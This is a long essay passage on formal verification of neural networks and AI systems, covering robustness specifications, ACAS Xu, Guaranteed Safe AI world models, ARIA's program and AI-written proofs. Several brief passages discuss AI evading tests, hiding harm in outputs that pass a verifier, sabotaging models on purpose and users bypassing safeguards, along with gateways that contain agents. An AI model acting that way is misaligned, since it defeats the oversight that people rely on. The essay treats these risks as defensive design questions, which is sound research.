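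The comparison figures come from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which examines the opposite failure, where a change within the ball alters which digit the image shows. The digit classifier tested was proven, for 87 percent of test images, to give the original image's correct label throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4. Within that ball, an editor can fade a white stroke to a brightness of 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand under this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 44 of them, at least 70 percent of the people who judged the image agreed on a new label.

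The classifier's answers matched people's labels for only 12 percent of the hand-edited digits, about as often as guessing would. The match rate was 63 percent for 100 digits that a program had edited, many of which people still read as before. The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original answer, but it did not account for edits that changed people's labels.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the program's edits at radius 0.4 that changed people's labels, an ordinary network's labels matched people's new labels 51 percent of the time. For five networks that researchers had designed or trained to be robust, the rates ranged from 8 to 27 percent.

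A prover could rule out some radii by logic alone. At ε = 0.5, a uniformly gray image lies in the ball around every image, so a network robust around every image would have to give them all the same label. But ε = 0.4 leads to no such contradiction, and Tramèr and colleagues learned that it was too large by asking people what they saw.

A smaller radius reduces this problem but excludes even more harmless changes, such as the shift. Fully solving both problems requires a different measure of distance, under which any two images with the same label are closer together than any two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure, and therefore writing the specification, is as hard as the original classification task, because a program with the measure and one labeled example of each digit could classify any new image perfectly by picking the nearest example.

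Handwritten digits are an easy case, and 0.4 is a much larger radius than anyone can certify for color photos. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had strongly robust networks to test. They also cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a photo of a cat look like a shower curtain. That is only twice the larger CIFAR-10 radius in the 2026 competition, so the radius seems to have little room to grow.

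### Attackers and unseen images

Many papers justify the ball as a model of an attacker who receives an image and may change each pixel slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Pirates who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers will put up with visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

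In each case the attacker does have a limit, for example that viewers must still be able to enjoy the match. A security proof would need that limit as its E, but it is about as hard to formalize as "stop sign". Gilmer and colleagues also point out that wind blows stop signs over, so a car has to cope with a missing sign even if its classifier is robust.

Norm balls also cover very few of the ordinary images a network will be given. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between all pairs of images of the same digit in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the closest pairs were much more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Proofs for every training image would therefore have covered none of the test images. Larger balls would not have fixed this, because they can contain adversarial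 examples. The network classified one such example as an 8, though it was at a distance of 0.2 from a training image of a 1.

Geng and colleagues propose a specification based on the network's own neurons. Each digit's pattern consists of the neurons that are active for at least 99 percent of its training images and those inactive for at least 99 percent. A verifier proved that every input with the pattern for 1 gets the label 1, even if it doesn't resemble a training image. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84 percent) and no test images of other digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes this approach as "identify then verify".

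The gain in coverage is large, but the pattern describes what the network classifies as a 1. The labels on the images connect the pattern to what people call a 1. A proof-only AI could find such patterns if it had the network and the labeled images, but it could not check the labels.

### ACAS Xu, whose inputs are physical quantities

Engineers could state more meaningful properties for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft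 lose their vertical separation determine which network to use.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a verifier and tested it on ten properties of these networks, including:

- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn.
- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict".
- If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn.

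For a verifier, these problems are much like norm-ball problems, because the inputs lie in a box and the scores have to satisfy an inequality. But engineers chose these boxes, and they can explain why a violation would be dangerous or wasteful, because each side of the box is a range of distances, angles or speeds.

Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing to prove one of the ten properties for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

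Faster verifiers did not make the properties they checked more reliable. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behavior acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so if they had advised a turn, they may do so again even when the other aircraft is distant. It took people who understood the system to decide that the mistake was in the specification.

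*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that experts write most specifications for neural networks, including some in VNN-COMP, and that the quality of these specifications is unclear. For networks that perform tasks inside computer systems, it proposes deriving specifications from reference algorithms, so that the knowledge comes from the people who wrote those algorithms.

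Even a correct property of ACAS Xu covers only the advice the system gives. As with McCarthy's control tower, a proof that the aircraft stay apart would also need assumptions about the sensors, how the aircraft receiving the advice responds, and what the other aircraft does.

### Replacing the ball with more realistic changes

Several VNN-COMP problems replace the ball with a set of changes that might really happen. The simplest are geometric. Shifts by whole pixels need no proof because anyone can run the network on every case. For example, moving a picture by at most one pixel in each direction gives only nine positions, including the original. Rotations vary continuously, so a verifier needs a formula for how each pixel's brightness depends on the angle. Somebody also has to choose the range of angles, and the right range depends on the subject. It can include a half turn for photos of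 cats but not for digits, because a 6 would become a 9.

A moving camera is harder to describe, because near objects shift more than distant ones. The MetaRoom problems use dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see as it moves or turns. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimeter or a four-thousandth of a degree. The verifier also receives only the darkest and brightest values that each pixel takes during the movement. These ranges again form a box, which includes many images that no camera position would produce. The proofs also apply only if the room still matches the scan, which it may not after somebody moves a chair or switches on a lamp.

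Some changes to an image have no convenient formula, so researchers train a second network to imitate them. In one set of problems, this network takes an image of a digit and a few control numbers and returns a slanted version of the digit. The verifier checks the classifier's answer for all control numbers within a ball around typical values. The best tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 properties and refuting 8. These proofs assume that the second network can produce every slant that occurs in practice, and that no control numbers in the ball turn the digit into something else.

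The safeNLP problems apply a similar method to sentences. They concern small networks that flag certain messages to chatbots, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, partly with a language model, and converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. A verifier then checks the network over the smallest box that contains all the versions. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. A refutation is hard to interpret because the point it finds in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs assume that the rewordings kept the original meaning and that what users type will fall inside the box.

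Simulators go furthest, because they can turn an image problem into one like ACAS Xu. One network steers an airplane along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers put an image generator in front of it, so the combined network takes the airplane's distance from the center line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. They could then check whether the steering stays close to a simple formula based on position and heading. Several tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If it learned from pictures without snow, probably no setting of the two numbers will produce a snowy taxiway, and the proof will leave out snow as the Thule designers left out the moon.

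Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that plans to verify AI systems against a formal world model move the problem around without solving it. Moving it can still help if the new assumption is easier to check. An engineer can compare a generator's pictures with photographs from a real taxiway and add snow to the training pictures if it is missing. An ℓ∞ ball can't be improved in this way because only its radius can be adjusted.

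### What the ball is good for

A norm ball is easy to state exactly, and it gives every tool the same problem, so researchers can measure progress from year to year. Proofs of robustness within the ball also ended the false claims that arose when researchers estimated robustness by attacking their own networks. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses that turned out to be weaker than reported when others attacked them. No attack within the ball can refute a correct proof, so Tramèr and colleagues had to show that the ball itself was the wrong specification.

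With a small enough radius, robustness is also a necessary condition for a good classifier. If people would give every image in the ball the same label but the network gives two, at least one of its labels is wrong. A counterexample then reveals a real error, even though a proof would cover few of the images the network will meet. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties of traffic-sign classifiers, with radii from 1 to 15 brightness steps, and no tool proved any of the 45. For digits at radius 0.4, robustness isn't necessary, since a network has to violate it to read the hand-edited digits as people do.

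A proof-only AI could write the formula for a norm ball around any list of numbers, because the formula requires no knowledge of stop signs or digits. But someone who has looked at the image has to supply the correct label and a radius within which that label stays correct.

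## Specifications for AI systems that act in the world

An AI system that balances a power grid or fills orders for synthetic DNA changes things outside the computer. Norm-ball robustness only relates a network's inputs to its outputs, so a specification of that kind cannot include the requirement that the power stay on. Formalizing that requirement means describing what happens in the world after the system acts.

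*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed writing specifications for AI systems that are too powerful for testing alone. Testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also behave well only because it detects a test.

### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

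The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier issues a certificate that the AI, or a particular output, has only acceptable effects if the world model is right.

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the proposal, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI's outputs would have to pass the verifier before they could affect the world.

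The world model serves as E, describing both the AI's surroundings and the consequences of its actions. The safety specification is about those consequences, so it is closer to R in Zave and Jackson's condition than to Φ. Someone has to write the world model, just as someone had to write McCarthy's theory of pilots and airplanes, and it has to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification.

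The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, and a limit that is certain to hold within the world model is at level 9. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier may still be searching for failures, but it can calculate how much of the search remains.

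### Ways to build the world model and the specification

They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test by comparing them with scientists' own models |
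| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for airplane controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control much of the surroundings. Writing them by hand may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as programs for experts to read. The same system can use a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

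Level 5 removes the need for knowledge in E, but it limits what the specification can require. For example, the specification could require that a medical AI never recommend more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but not that the patient recover, because in some possible world the drug is poison.

The options for the safety specification have their own scale:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
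| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Formulas in which neural networks decide whether a concept such as "pedestrian" applies |
| 5 | Formulas that an AI assembles from parts that people have audited |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for broad safety properties |
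| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in every context |

At level 4, a rule for a car might be G(pedestrian → braking), where a network decides from the camera image whether *pedestrian* is true. A proof of this rule covers only the people the network recognizes.

Most of this work takes knowledge that a proof-only AI lacks, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose that human experts supply the world model and the specification, with help from other AI systems. They suggest leaving the proofs to an AI that can only add proven facts to a library. This AI would learn from mathematics and computer science, so it would know little else about the world and have few opportunities to seek power.

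### When the world model may be wrong

Suppose that at each step the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. If a verifier proves that the AI stays safe for n steps according to the model, the probability that it stays safe in the world is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. A prover can calculate the bound, but the value of ε has to come from evidence about how well the model predicts the world.

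People are hard to predict, so the model can include a range of possible human behaviors without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. A model of a street might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 meters per second. The seL4 team similarly allowed a hardware register to return any value. Including a wider range of behavior makes the assumption safer but permits the AI fewer actions. If the model let pedestrians jump in front of a car at any moment, the verifier could certify the car only if it stayed parked.

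Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. This limits the damage from a bad model only if the monitor detects the divergence before harm occurs.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's provable hardware

In a 2023 paper, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, made a more sweeping argument. Its title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general abilities like those of people.

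According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that also cover a machine's physical parts, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Engineers would start with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors, and use physics to prove that each part meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then build larger systems from the proven parts. Where possible, Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary software that a prover can handle. An AI could write this software or extract it from a trained network.

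Some systems proposed for formal verification have short specifications. Examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and a sensor that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Developers would keep using neural networks for those tasks and would need another way to make the networks safe.

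### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Another of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose a program screens the orders for such a machine, and L is a list of forbidden sequences. The specification could be:

for every order s: if s contains a sequence from L, the machine does not make s.

DNA sequences are strings of the letters A, C, G and T, so a prover could verify the screening program much as it would verify a sorting routine. E includes the assumptions that the machine makes only what the program approves, that nobody can alter the list and that each bottle of chemicals has the right label.

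The list needs some biology to be useful. Cells read the DNA that codes for a protein three letters at a time, and most triplets stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so very different sequences can code for the same protein. CTGTCA and TTAAGC differ in five of their six letters, yet both code for leucine followed by serine, as do 34 other sequences. Someone can account for this overlap by adding the table of all 64 triplets to E and forbidding every sequence that codes for a listed protein. The proof is still feasible, but the prover could not have worked out the table, just as it could not work out a chip's addition table.

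Even this specification allows a dangerous protein that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious one, under which the machine must reject any sequence that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that harm health. It must also accept sequences that benefit health, since otherwise a machine that refused every order would pass. The world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which would require a formal account of much of biology. Somebody would also have to define harm in a way that distinguishes viruses from gene therapies, some of which also put DNA into a patient's cells.

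Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that about 40 percent of human RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA, is still unknown. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life. These are strong objections to a proof that nothing harmful is made, but they do not apply to the proof about a list.

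Ammann proposes an intermediate approach, which is to show that a virus cannot get into human cells. That may be enough to show that it cannot infect people. A verifier would model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein could let the virus in. The model would need to cover only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, which is far more manageable than modeling a whole body.

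The model may raise false alarms, and Ammann accepts that it would block some helpful gene therapies. But it must never miss a pair that lets a virus in, and only laboratory work could give people confidence in that. The test also does not cover toxins and crop diseases, which can do harm without any virus entering a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that the scheme is too hard for now.

### Whether the world model can be good enough

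Dickson objects more broadly that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete symbolic rules that a prover would need, so a guarantee can only apply to a simplified model. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee about its software but not about the landing. Ammann agrees, but replies that the model has to be accurate without being exact. A statement that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature.

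Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. Google's researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain. Ammann again proposes allowing a range, since a proof that covers many starting states doesn't require knowing which one is real. This works well if the range is narrow enough for the AI to still do something useful, which depends on the task.

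Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers would still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. Written assumptions are useful for a power grid, whose operators can compare them with measurements, but less useful for human behavior, which nobody can model well.

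They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI only has to predict whether its plan will work, while a verifier also has to predict the plan's side effects.

Dickson expects any real-world guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough if a backup controller is ready to take over. Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot at 4 meters per second, and the brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, so it needs 4 meters to stop. Before each move, the verifier checks whether a simple braking program could still stop the robot in time after that move. If not, the braking program takes over immediately. This check doesn't require predicting the AI's route, but it does require knowing how well the brakes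 work. On a wet floor that halves their effect, the robot needs 8 meters, and the certificate fails because its assumption about the brakes is wrong, as the assumption about the wheels was at Warsaw.

This approach also requires a safe state to return to, such as a robot coming to a stop. A chatbot has no equivalent once someone has read its message. Ammann concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI is a poor fit for problems that depend on what one individual does, and for chatbots, whose natural language is too open-ended. Ammann sees more promise in areas with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will together provide broad protection.

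A clever AI might also hide something harmful in an output that passes the verifier. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one output meets the specification, as when sorting a list of whole numbers. The AI could then choose only between giving that output and giving none. Few tasks outside mathematics have a single acceptable answer, so Ammann also suggests just limiting how much choice the AI has.

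Dickson argues that AI will help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and that an AI able to write models and specifications would already be dangerous. Ammann expects narrower AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples, while people audit the result. Ammann opposes fully automating the modeling because a misaligned assistant could introduce errors on purpose. Bob similarly worried about letting the provability oracle suggest theorems.

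### How ARIA's program changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is spending £59 million on a program to develop these ideas. Its founding director, Dalrymple, predicted in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) that people would eventually build models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. The original plan was to develop modeling tools, train AI systems to use them, and show that the results could safely run things like energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA funded nine teams in April 2025 to work on safety-critical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

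ARIA cancelled the AI training that November. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications but let the existing projects finish. The program's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this decision to an assumption that proved wrong. The agency had thought developers might not make high-risk models openly available, so it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service.

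Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out a new plan, dated May 2026, that moves the £18 million for AI training into tools. Ammann also writes that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verifiers has become less likely. The program, which ends in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

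ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that modeling the physical world failed. But it moves the program to an area where E is easier to write. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), treats attacks that work purely by sending data to software as a bounded problem that people could, in principle, fully describe. It excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical leaks such as timing. ARIA estimates that purely software-based attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

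Because a specification may be incomplete, the call plans eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify software for six weeks, independent attackers try to break it for a week, and everyone reviews the results in the last week. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

To develop a world model of pharmaceutical supply chains, a team in one of the earlier projects, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. The team then built a library of mathematical models and is testing applications with companies. The program is still working toward verified AI control of physical systems. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The program is also funding ways for people to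 write and audit those.

### What people can specify for AI agents today

Limits on access are among the most useful formal specifications for AI agents. Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices. The agent may read one folder, send email to a list of addresses and pay out up to £500 a day. Every request goes through a small gateway program with this specification:

- The gateway carries out a request only if the company's policy permits it.
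- The payments on any one day never add up to more than £500.

Engineers can verify the gateway without analyzing the agent's neural network, and the proof holds even if the agent tries to break the rules. E has to include the assumptions that the agent can't act except through the gateway and can't alter the gateway's memory. A kernel like seL4 can help ensure both. But the agent could still pay a forged invoice for £400 or send a listed customer a false statement, because the policy has no rules about forgery or truth.

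ARIA's call sketches a similar specification for a private network, in which only authorized devices may find and reach each other. This must still hold after someone's access ends. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists containment and limits on autonomy among the properties that formal verification can support.

Other tasks vary widely in how much of the requirement a formula can express:

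| Requirement | Formal specification |
|---|---|
| A program that an AI translates from C to Rust works as before | Both programs behave the same on all permitted inputs |
| A self-driving car avoids collisions | A formula about positions and speeds, with an E that covers sensors, roads and other drivers |
| A DNA synthesizer makes no listed pathogen | A rule about matching sequences |
| A household robot never harms anyone | Only for particular harms, such as hitting a person too hard |
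| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | None that covers the requirement |
| An AI never lies | None that covers the requirement |

A self-driving car can have a useful specification even though nobody has a formula for "pedestrian". Engineers can specify how far the car must stay from other objects without specifying what its image classifier should do, but they still need assumptions about how often the classifier misses an object.

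Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so a specification that forbids harmful advice needs a world model that includes the reader's life. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. The world model could then leave out the reader's life, but a verifier would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. A definition of lying also requires knowing what the AI believes, since an AI that repeats a mistake it believes isn't lying.

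## How much of the proof labor machines can remove

When engineers can write a usable specification, as they can for the invoice gateway or the list of forbidden DNA sequences, most of the remaining work used to be proof, and AI systems now do much of it. The savings depend on what share of the effort went into proofs and how much of a proof a machine can work out from the program and specification alone.

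### A loop that packs bottles

Suppose a wine merchant has a bottles and crates that hold b bottles each. A program works out how many crates to fill. It starts with q = 0 full crates and r = a loose bottles, and then runs a loop:

while r ≥ b: subtract b from r and add 1 to q

The specification is that, at the end, a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, so no bottle has gone missing and too few are left over to fill another crate.

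With 14 bottles and crates of 6, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 14) to (1, 8) to (2, 2). A proof has to cover every a and b, so it can't follow the rounds one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every round keeps true. Here a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0 will do:

- At the start, q is 0 and r is a, so q × b + r = a.
- Each round moves b bottles from r into a new crate, and (q + 1) × b + (r − b) is the same number as q × b + r. The loop runs only when r is at least b, so r never becomes negative.
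- The loop stops only when r < b. Together with the invariant, this gives the specification.

The prover also has to show that the loop stops. Each round lowers r by b, so the loop stops if b is at least 1. If b is 0, r never changes and the loop runs forever. A prover can find this counterexample and propose the missing assumption, b ≥ 1, but someone at the shop has to say whether the program might receive a crate size of 0.

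The invariant is an intermediate statement and contains no facts about wine, so a machine can guess at it freely.

Larger programs need many lemmas, and a machine can invent those in much the same way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, give the example of a program that takes a list where one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and finds the number that appears once. Their system might split the goal into two lemmas: searching the list for the answer finds one copy, and searching for any other number in it finds two. Lean must accept a proof that the lemmas imply the goal, and random tests must fail to refute either lemma. The system also checks whether the lemmas are simpler than the goal by counting the operators in each statement. Here the goal has 18, and the lemmas have 7 and 8. Without the random tests, the system could reduce any goal to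 a false lemma, which would imply the goal but could never be proved.

### Specifications inferred from the code

Suppose the programmer had typed r > b instead of r ≥ b. With 12 bottles and crates of 6, the program now fills one crate and leaves 6 bottles loose. An AI that has to write a specification from this program alone might find that whenever a and b are at least 1, a = q × b + r and 1 ≤ r ≤ b. This is true, and the proof is as easy as before, but the theorem describes what the code does, including the mistake.

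The apparent slip may be deliberate, because a merchant who always keeps at least one bottle for the shop window would want exactly this program. The code is the same whether or not the behavior is intended, so nobody can tell whether it is a mistake by reasoning about the code alone.

An inferred specification can still help check that a program translated into another language behaves like the original. A reader may also notice the mistake more easily in "1 ≤ r ≤ b" than in the loop. In both cases, somebody has to decide whether the original behavior was right.

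Agents also find bugs while formalizing code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, some of which occurred only when two operations ran in a particular order. Claude could presumably tell that these were bugs because it knows a lot about what such software is for. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, warn that a formal model written this way is Claude's interpretation of the code. If the formal model leaves out an error-handling path, the proofs will still succeed.

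### A limit on the savings

Let s be the share of a project's effort that goes into specification, and suppose machines make everything else k times cheaper. The remaining effort, as a fraction of the original, is

s + (1 − s)/k

Even if machines did all the proof work, the effort of writing the specification would remain. If specification took 10 percent of a project's effort, automating the proofs could reduce the total effort by at most a factor of ten.

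The table applies this to seL4 and CompCert. The CompCert share is calculated from lines of text, on the assumption that a line of specification took about as long to write as any other line.

| What counts as specification | s | Effort left if k = 10 | Effort left if k = 100 | Effort left if the rest is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, abstract specification only | 1.5% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
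| seL4, abstract specification and prototype | 10.3% | 19.2% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| seL4, later description of capabilities | 29.5% | 36.6% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| CompCert, definitions of C and the PowerPC | 4.0% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

If people still have to write the abstract specification and machines cut the rest of the work by a factor of k, seL4's 273 person-months shrink to 31 when k is 10 and to fewer than 7 when k is 100. Specification makes up half of the remaining work when k is 67. If people also have to build the prototype, at least 28 person-months remain, however large k is. This second estimate is the better guide for a new kernel, which somebody has to design. The first is more realistic for an existing kernel whose behavior already satisfies its users.

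Pure mathematics comes close to s = 0. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line to state, and Lean's library already contained the statement. Mathematicians had expected the formal proof to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude finished it in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. People's only mathematical input was occasional instructions about which part to do next.

The formula holds the effort of specification fixed, but AI systems can reduce it by drafting specifications too. On the other hand, some of the effort behind seL4's proofs went into correcting the specifications. A faster prover exposes such errors sooner, but people still need time to decide what the kernel should do.

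Projects can also share the work of building a machine model. The two large verification projects of late 2026 both verified compiled programs, so they needed a processor model but not a separate model for each programming language.

### No-crash theorems for 123 libraries

Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, which pass a block of bytes to a function in the library. A program called a fuzzer runs each test repeatedly with different bytes until something crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 of these libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

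OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzzer can show only that the inputs it tried caused no crash. The theorems state that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library.

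This property needed very little new thought about each library. Nearly everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already worked out how to call it, including which function has to set up the memory before another one can use it. Without this information, a prover might call functions in the wrong order and report crashes that no real user would see. The specification therefore contains knowledge about how to use each library, but people had written that knowledge down years earlier for another purpose.

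E models a RISC-V processor and the Linux system around the program. Most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library, as Anthropic acknowledges. The theorems don't cover the programs compiled for those machines, although a bug in the source code would often affect them as well as the verified programs.

Accounts of the project's size differ. OpenNET gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Tom Smith, 2026) gives the same total, but Keles writes of a billion lines. At 600,000 lines each, proofs for 239 entry points would come to 143 million lines, which is fairly close to 180 million. A total of a billion would require more than 4 million lines per entry point, so the smaller total is much more plausible.

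Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. In one case, certain inputs made libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of a block of memory. A theorem that such a program never crashes is false until someone fixes the bug, so the failed proof leads to the bug.

A library can satisfy its no-crash theorem and still do the wrong thing. A decompression program that turned every file into the word "hello" would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, which break implicit rules about how software should work and rarely cause a failure that automated tools detect. It calls these rules invariants, but they differ from the loop invariant in the bottle program. A prover can discover a loop invariant because the proof shows whether it works. An implicit rule is part of the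 requirement, so it has to come from somebody who knows it.

In one part of the Theorem project, Claude proved a much stronger property, namely that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the public standard. The property came from that standard, in which people had described the format in detail, but a person or a model still had to translate the document into formulas.

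### The same approach on ordinary PCs

A week later the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published similar work for x86, the instruction set of most PCs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that this takes more proof because a program linked with the usual C library runs about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches its own code as one in the RISC-V setting. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler library and 316, with 45 jumps between them, in the version chosen for Zellic's processor.

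Both routines do the same job, so the same specification could cover both, even if one needs a proof many times longer. Automated proof helps most in cases like this. People once had a strong reason to verify simple, slow code instead of the fast code everyone uses, and that reason weakens as machines take over the proofs.

However, the machine model becomes harder to write, and E becomes more specific. Leip's example assumes that the processor is the one in Zellic's test machine, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Φ also has a gap, because the theorem still holds if the program crashes or gets stuck during start-up, before it reaches its own code. The theorem does limit what the program may do in that time. These conditions may be reasonable for a first result.

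Leip expects the model to be worth the effort of building it, because the statements about each program stay short. That seems right for theorems that a program won't crash, but somebody has to write a new statement of what each program is supposed to do.

### A Signal program verified in four weeks

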